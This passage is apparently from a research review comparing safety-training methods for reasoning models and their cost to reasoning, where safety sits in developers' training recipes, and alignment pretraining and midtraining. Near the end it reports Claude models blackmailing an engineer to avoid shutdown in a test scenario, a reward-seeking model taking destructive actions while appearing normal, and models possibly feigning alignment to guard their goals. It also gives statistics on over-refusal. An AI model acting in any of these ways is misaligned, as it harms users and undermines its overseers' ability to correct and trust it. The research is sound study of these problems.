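| Qwen3-8B | 26.0%, 5.6% | 0.4%, 1.2% | 76.1%, 78.4% |
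| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0%, 55.9% | 0.0%, 1.2% | 53.8%, 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0%, 24.9% | 0.4%, 1.6% | 67.7%, 67.6% |

Reasoning accuracy rose by about 1 point on average across the seven models in the study, but some models remained quite harmful. ThinkSafe can only bring out safety knowledge that a model already has, and the small DeepSeek model may have had little. The tests may also understate how harmful the ThinkSafe models are, because the same classifier filtered their training data and judged harmfulness in the tests.

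### Beyond SFT: reinforcement learning as the last stage

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, replace imitation with reinforcement learning. The prompts come from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with filtered safe responses. The model writes its own reasoning and answer to each prompt, and a general-purpose reward model scores the whole response. The REINFORCE++ algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to a KL penalty.

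In practice, this is last-stage safety training with some protection for earlier skills, because the training set has no reasoning problems, although Jia and colleagues describe it as optimizing safety and reasoning jointly. The table compares it with supervised training on STAR-1's own responses. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are safety tests scored from 0 to 1, and the reasoning score is the average of four benchmarks.

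| | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| Supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| Supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning did better on every measure, though supervised training on good data didn't lower average reasoning performance here either. The paper's evidence against supervised training comes more from two other datasets, R2D-R1 and SafeChain. R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's reasoning score by nearly 8 points. SafeChain lowered it by 3 points and reduced the model's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. Lee and colleagues also found that training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain raised its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. The DeepSeek model that generated SafeChain may have been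 less safe than Qwen3 already was.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce the safer model. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO trained on a safety reward, using Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO took 21.3 hours, against 3.05 for ThinkSafe, and did worse on the combined score for harm and over-refusal (37.0% against 29.7%, where lower is better). GRPO's reasoning accuracy was slightly higher, at 45.7% against 44.0%. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts to ThinkSafe nearly closed the accuracy gap and lowered the combined score to 26.4%.

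### AlphaAlign and SAVeR²: safety and usefulness together

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, use a reward that needs little more than a label saying whether each prompt is harmful. The model first writes out its view of whether the request is safe, then answers. One program checks the format, and another looks for standard refusal phrases. For harmless prompts, a reward model also compares the helpfulness of several answers. The total reward is

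$$R = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful,} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r + (1 - V_r)\max(z, 0) & \text{if it is harmless.} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_f$ is 1 if the format is right, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's helpfulness exceeds the group's average. A refusal therefore earns $r_a$ on a harmful prompt and loses $r_a$ on a harmless one. PPO optimizes safety and helpfulness jointly in fewer than 200 steps, but it starts from models that already have their main abilities.

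| Model | Successful jailbreaks, before and after | Harmless requests accepted, before and after | GSM8K change | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6%, 6.4% | 88.9%, 91.3% | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0%, 2.4% | 88.9%, 91.3% | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1%, 0.3% | 96.3%, 93.1% | +2.9 | −1.6 |

The paper concludes that AlphaAlign maintains or improves general ability, but the Llama model's score in school mathematics fell by 8 points, which is a substantial loss. The models in these tests were ordinary chat models. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaAlign to distilled DeepSeek reasoning models, and average accuracy on mathematics, code and general knowledge fell by 2.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.6 at 7 billion and 9.0 at 14 billion. Joint training on safety and helpfulness doesn't protect reasoning ability if the reward doesn't measure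 reasoning.

SAVeR² does test it. After a short supervised warm-up, each update combines harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and mathematics and code problems with checkable answers. If the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

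If the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $g_s = (-1, 2)$, the projection changes the safety gradient to $(0, 2)$, which no longer opposes reasoning, at least for a very small step. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 52.1% to 99.0%, while average capability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. Removing the projection lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 points on a coding test, so most of the protection for reasoning ability seems to come from other parts of the method.

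Sun and colleagues write that the projection effectively eliminates the tax, but their theorem only bounds it by a sum that grows with the squares of the step sizes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar projection in a last-stage method but describes the protection as local and limited to the reference tasks the developer chose.

### Is the tax inherent?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the answer into its definition, under which safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The measured losses vary too much for that to be convincing. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, trained five distilled DeepSeek models on their dataset. Safety rose by 40 points on average and reasoning fell by 1.1, with a gain of 1.3 points in the largest model. Four studies have now used STAR-1 on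 the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each with its own settings and reasoning tests:

| Study | Reasoning change with STAR-1 | Other methods in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | −3.0 | |
| Lee and colleagues | −1.0 | ThinkSafe, +0.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.0 | Reinforcement learning, +1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | −4.0 | SAVeR², −0.7; AlphaAlign, −5.6 |

Training on the same examples lowers scores by 0 to 4 points, and that range is larger than the advantage reported for most of the newer methods over STAR-1. Comparisons across papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is best.

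Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, directly tested whether unfamiliar data cause the safety tax. They had s1.1-7B restate existing safety data in its own words, discarded rewrites that were too long or commented on the task, and trained the model on the rest. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

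| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. Even the DirectRefusal result may not be due to familiarity alone, because rewriting also replaces a thousand copies of one sentence with more varied text.

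Lee and colleagues provide further evidence by swapping data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points when it trained on data that R1-Distill-1.5B wrote. Imitating a weaker model can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen3-1.7B ended at about 42%, well below R1-Distill-1.5B's 54%. However, unfamiliar data are not always harmful. STAR-1's text was much less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than its own text (perplexity 7.35 versus 1.55, where 1 is perfectly predictable), yet training on STAR-1 left its reasoning unchanged.

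How far the weights move seems to matter at least as much. DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.5 points in Lee and colleagues' tests, which all used LoRA, compared with 31 points when Huang and colleagues trained all the weights of s1.1-32B. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA training on refusals made models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. A rank-1 update, the smallest possible with LoRA, was enough. The learning rate may matter too. Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points when trained on the original STAR-1 data at a learning rate five times that of Wang and colleagues and ten times that of Jia and colleagues, though the starting model was also different.

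When Xie and colleagues combined rewritten data with a memory-saving form of LoRA, safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and reasoning from 57.8% to 59.2%. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the control run on the original data apparently did not change the model. The safety scores from that run are exactly the same as the untrained model's on three benchmarks. Still, a 60-point gain in safety with no measured loss of reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training inevitably weakens reasoning.

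Safety training may still slightly weaken other abilities in some models. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) shows that safety updates don't affect other abilities if the two occupy perpendicular directions in the weights, but interfere somewhat if they overlap. The large losses in the Safety Tax study, however, seem to come mainly from repetitive data and heavy updates to all the weights.

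### Over-refusal as lost optimality

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning benchmarks don't measure. For example, the best safe policy would answer someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that refuses loses reward without preventing any harm. A rover loses optimality in the same way when it stays off safe ground that it has not certified.

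XSTest measures this loss with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In tests by Lee and colleagues, DirectRefusal raised the share of these prompts that Qwen3-0.6B refused from 5.2% to 83.6%. Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples raised its safety from 38.3% to 98.2%, but reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 100% to 30%. The model evidently needed little training to refuse, but ten harmful examples did not teach it when not to.

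Over-refusal may also account for part of the reasoning tax, because a model that refuses a math problem doesn't try to solve it. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B's answers to MATH500 problems shared few words with its earlier answers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to refusal templates that the model kept repeating.

Adding harmless examples to the training data reduces refusals of harmless prompts, but usually makes the model somewhat less safe. Wang and colleagues added up to 915 harmless requests modelled on harmful ones to STAR-1. The share of XSTest prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning improved slightly. In SAVeR², similar data cut refusals on three sets of harmless prompts from 47.7% to 22.3%, while safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The original reasoning model had refused only 4.7%, so even this joint method left the model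 considerably less useful.

These rates apply to prompts chosen to look dangerous. If such prompts make up 1% of real traffic, a model that refuses half of them refuses one prompt in 200 overall. That loss would be small for a general assistant but serious for a service used by nurses or security staff, whose ordinary questions often sound alarming.

### What refusal benchmarks miss

AIR-Bench scores a model by how often it refuses risky requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Beyond SFT* reports no test of over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of its safety gain came from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

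Most of these tests also give every harmful answer the same weight. One example in the Safety Tax study is a request for "the f word" in Spanish, and the classifier marks the answer as harmful. A developer might reasonably accept many such answers to avoid one that helps somebody make a weapon.

A safe final answer can also follow unsafe reasoning, which matters if users can read the chain of thought. *SAVeR²* scores the two separately. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.6% for its answers but only 38.0% for its reasoning. SAVeR² raised these scores to 98.8% and 73.0%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points. AlphaAlign, whose reward checks only the final answer, raised the 14-billion-parameter model's answer score from 85.1% to 97.1%, while its reasoning score fell from 38.4% to 15.1%. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) found a similar gap when it removed the part of its training that targets reasoning.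 The model's reasoning was then unsafe on 29% to 50% of prompts, depending on the benchmark.

Finally, Lee and colleagues tested ThinkSafe only on single prompts and left longer conversations and tool use to future work. A model that refuses every request for a poison recipe can still guess a patient's dose, as the agents in Plaut's study did.

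## Published language-model recipes: where developers place safety training

Several developers of open reasoning models train first on problems with checkable answers and then on human preferences. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the largest Qwen3 models. The model first imitates worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science, then goes through reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. A third, supervised stage teaches it to answer with or without a chain of thought. The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, and it is the only stage described as using a reward model built from human preferences, with the aim of improving helpfulness, engagement and style. The report mentions no safety data or safety reward in its description of the four stages. The same team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also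 divides reinforcement learning into reasoning and general parts.

This omission makes the Qwen3 models hard to use as evidence about order. Qwen3-8B refused most harmful requests in the tests by Lee and colleagues, so it learned to refuse at some point in training. But instead of putting it through the four stages, the developers trained it and the other small Qwen3 models to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, which took a tenth of the computing time. It may therefore have copied the larger models' refusals.

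*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes DeepSeek-R1's recipe as two rounds of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. It then fine-tuned the model on the model's own best answers and applied reinforcement learning again. This sequence alone doesn't show where safety training happens, since any of the four stages could include it. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 seem to follow the same broad plan of training on checkable tasks before preferences, though for GLM-4.5 this is inferred only from the order of sections in its report.

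*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon took a base model with 106 billion parameters through eight training stages, and gives reasons for their order. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training against a reward model that stands in for human preferences. No earlier stage explicitly checks the final answers for harmful content, so the last stage is the first to target harmlessness, along with helpfulness and brevity.

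The developers put this stage last because a model can game a learned reward more easily than a test of whether a program runs, and a late start leaves it less time to do so. This reason has little to do with preserving safety. Chang and colleagues add that their order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same weights. The gains in capability held up anyway. The score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, was 77.8% after the stage that targeted it and 76.9% four stages later. The developers report no such figure for harmlessness, because none of the benchmarks they list measures harmful answers.

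Other recent developers combine their training objectives or train for each one separately. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe models for agentic work. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed for safety throughout. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that Anthropic has used on its Claude models since Claude Opus 4.5.

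| Model | Order of stages | Where safety or preference training enters | Mixed with capability training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, largest models | Worked reasoning; reasoning RL; supervised fusion of two answer modes; general RL | Preference reward in the last stage; no safety reward named | Yes, among more than 20 kinds of task |
| Rufus-Air | Supervised; RL on reasoning, code and instructions; three agent stages; RLHF | Last stage | No |
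| Muse Glimmer | Supervised; distillation; RL | Human-feedback reward in the RL stage | Yes, with reasoning and agentic rewards |
| Beam | Two experts, each supervised then RL; distillation into one model | A separate alignment expert | Only when the experts are combined |
| JT-Safe-V2 | Pretraining; supervised; RL | All three | Yes |
| Claude, since Opus 4.5 | Documents about intended values; supervised; RL | All three | Harmlessness tasks are a subset of the RL tasks |

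(RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

Beam's developers train one expert for agentic tasks and another for alignment, then distill both into a single model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the experts' word probabilities. This design is neither staged nor joint in the usual sense. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks can't erode the alignment expert because the two experts have separate weights. Recovery RL separates its task and recovery policies for a similar reason, but Beam ends with one set of weights, so any conflict between the experts returns during distillation.

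### A recipe presented as joint

Feng and colleagues at China Mobile's JIUTIAN Research object that most safety methods act as an outer layer on a finished model. They instead add safety signals at every stage of training. In pretraining, they begin documents with notes on their source, date, subject, credibility and safety attributes. The notes serve as context, and the model is not trained to predict them. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt includes a prefix instructing the model to answer carefully and safely, and the developers keep only teacher-written answers that meet their standards for quality and safety.

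The reinforcement learning reward has four parts: factual accuracy, safety, format and helpfulness. Helpfulness includes checks on mathematics and code, so safety and capability affect the same updates, as they do in Safe RLHF. A stronger model judges each answer against a list of risk categories, and violations incur a penalty. The description gives no weights for the four parts. If the penalty is a fixed number, a large enough gain on the other parts could outweigh it, as with the robot that collides despite a 100-point deduction.

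The recipe therefore combines safety with other training goals within each stage, but supervised training still comes before reinforcement learning. The developers also update the reference model periodically, which weakens the pull toward earlier behaviour. Such updates would be riskier in a stage that rewarded only reasoning.

JT-Safe-V2 scores 99.4% or more on three tests of agreement with stated core values, and Feng and colleagues credit its balanced safety results to their design. But they compare it with models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which differ from it in data, size and many other ways. Those comparisons can't separate the effect of joint training from that of more or better safety data.

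### One published comparison of orders

A recipe records what a developer chose, and that choice may rest on habit, cost or unpublished experiments. A good final model doesn't show that another training order would have been worse.

Chang and colleagues report one comparison, which concerns capabilities. Training on instruction following brought larger gains when it started from the model already trained on reasoning than when it started from the supervised model. This supports putting reasoning first, but a full test would also run the reasoning stage after the instruction stage and compare the two finished models. The developers took the order from earlier experiments, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations.

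Their trials of the last stage suggest that the choice of data can matter as much as when it is used. When they used unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, the model became noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. When they filtered the prompts, the mathematics and instruction-following scores they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

### Safety in pretraining

Developers can also start before any of these stages, by changing the pretraining text. Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or escape control, and a model told to act as an AI assistant may behave like the systems they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

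One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

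The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and written none for the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
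|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit extended to questions without matching documents, though these were fairly similar to the other questions because the same language model wrote both sets in the same two-choice format.

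All four models then had the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. That figure is rough because the instruction itself lowers the rate of misaligned choices.

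This was a mild test of persistence, because post-training did little to contradict what the model had learned in pretraining. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous information, while the pretraining documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it.

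Developers can use the method without pretraining a new model. When the researchers added the good examples only in a short extra stage at the end, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The short stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, but each model was trained only once, so some of the drop may be chance.

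### Does it survive reinforcement learning?

Tice and colleagues did not apply RLVR. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test that included RLVR, using a model similar to the company's o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version of the model was trained on 340 million tokens (word fragments) of Tice and colleagues' documents on well-behaved AI, another was trained on as many tokens about badly behaved AI, and a third had no midtraining. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect of the documents.

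After reinforcement learning, the three versions still ranked in the expected order on the original study's multiple-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of chat behaviour, the two versions trained on text about AI scored about the same and matched or beat the third. On agentic tests, which included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly.

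The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. The experiment doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the fading, because OpenAI also used a different model, less text and much more varied tests. In chat, exposure to the topic seems to have mattered more than whether the AI in the documents behaved well. OpenAI suggests that the documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training.

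Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of safety training persisted better, though under easier conditions. They trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, and on stories about AI systems that act on those values. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They then trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning, and the versions with constitutional training kept their advantage. However, the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded the same kind of behavior that the documents encouraged. The result doesn't show that the advantage would last through long training on mathematics or code.

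### Teaching reasons before behaviour

The content of early training may matter as much as its timing. Kutasov and colleagues first tried supervised examples in which the model turned down a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like those in the test. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data instead showed the model advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test.

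*Model spec midtraining* adds a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents about how it should behave and why. Two models with identical fine-tuning can then generalize to different values, depending on how the documents explained the behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, adding 41 million tokens of these documents beat fine-tuning alone at every amount of fine-tuning data, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

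Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effects of such training are easily undone. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

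The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lower price over the charter, and the model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a chat test would have missed the change. The same method worked in reverse. In a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, the preference for the cheapest crews fell from 92% to 46%.

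In a smaller model, replacing supervised examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then picked the cheaper crew. Most of these experiments used one run per setting, and the task is far simpler than real work.

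Midtraining was somewhat better at instilling rules that fine-tuning omitted than at preserving rules that fine-tuning contradicted. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. At 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%.

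### Can early training fix a model's goals?

Some researchers worry that the order Qwen3 uses could cause a more fundamental problem than lost refusals. Long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might give a model goals of its own, such as passing the test by any means, before it has learned much about human preferences. If the model recognizes that it is in training, it might feign agreement with its developers to protect those goals. Preference training would then change how the model behaves under observation, but not its goals. Tice and colleagues, who discuss this risk under the names "goal guarding" and "goal crystallisation", suggest that starting post-training with a model whose values are already close to the intended ones could reduce it, but they did not test this.

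The argument assumes that reinforcement learning teaches models goals as well as skills, and that these goals differ from what the developers want. The voyage experiment partly supports the first assumption. Its training rewards were the same whether a model followed the charter or chose the lowest price, yet after reinforcement learning without a chain of thought, models with different midtraining all came to favour the lowest price by a small majority. OpenAI's experiment is less worrying. As its models trained on mathematics, code and question answering, without any safety training, their scores improved on every chat test except the one about blackmail.

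Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's tendency to blackmail to gaps in its safety training rather than to capability training, partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning in their experiment. The tasks in that experiment targeted harmlessness, so the result is weak evidence about capability training.

The argument also depends on the model keeping its goals through later training. A common objection is that models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 can't reason well enough to carry out such a plan without writing their reasoning down. This objection weakens as models improve. Another is that late safety training works, since Xie and colleagues needed only ten examples to change how a reasoning model answered harmful requests. But a model protecting its goals would also refuse harmful requests in a test. Baines and colleagues cite a Claude model that Anthropic researchers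 deliberately trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward but looked the same as an ordinary model in chat tests.

If preference training comes first, later stages can weaken its effects, as they did in the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested. Flawed rewards could do subtler damage if they teach a well-meaning model that cheating earns reward. Mixing in preference data throughout would help, but if most of the last updates still reward task success, they may counteract it. A developer could also train on preferences both before and after the checkable tasks. This requires an extra stage, and the final stage would still have to deal with any goals the model had picked up in between.

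The two worries rest on opposite assumptions about how long the effects of early training last. If early goals resist later training, safety should come first, and it will tend to survive. If later training easily overwrites earlier goals, safety should come last, and goals from reinforcement learning will not be much of an obstacle. Both orders fail only if reinforcement learning has more lasting effects than preference training. The voyage experiment shows that a few contrary examples can overturn a motivation learned from documents, which counts against the idea that early goals are hard to change. But a goal that a model has acted on through thousands of rewarded attempts may be more durable than one learned only from documents.

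Order might also affect how far developers can trust a model's chain of thought. Preference training that comes after the model has learned to reason at length might teach it to write reasoning that only looks harmless, even when the reward covers just the final answer. Others expect more of this misleading reasoning if harmlessness training comes first, because the model would then learn to reason under that pressure from the start. In AlphaAlign, rewarding only the final answers left the largest model's reasoning visibly less safe, which is one piece of evidence against the first view.
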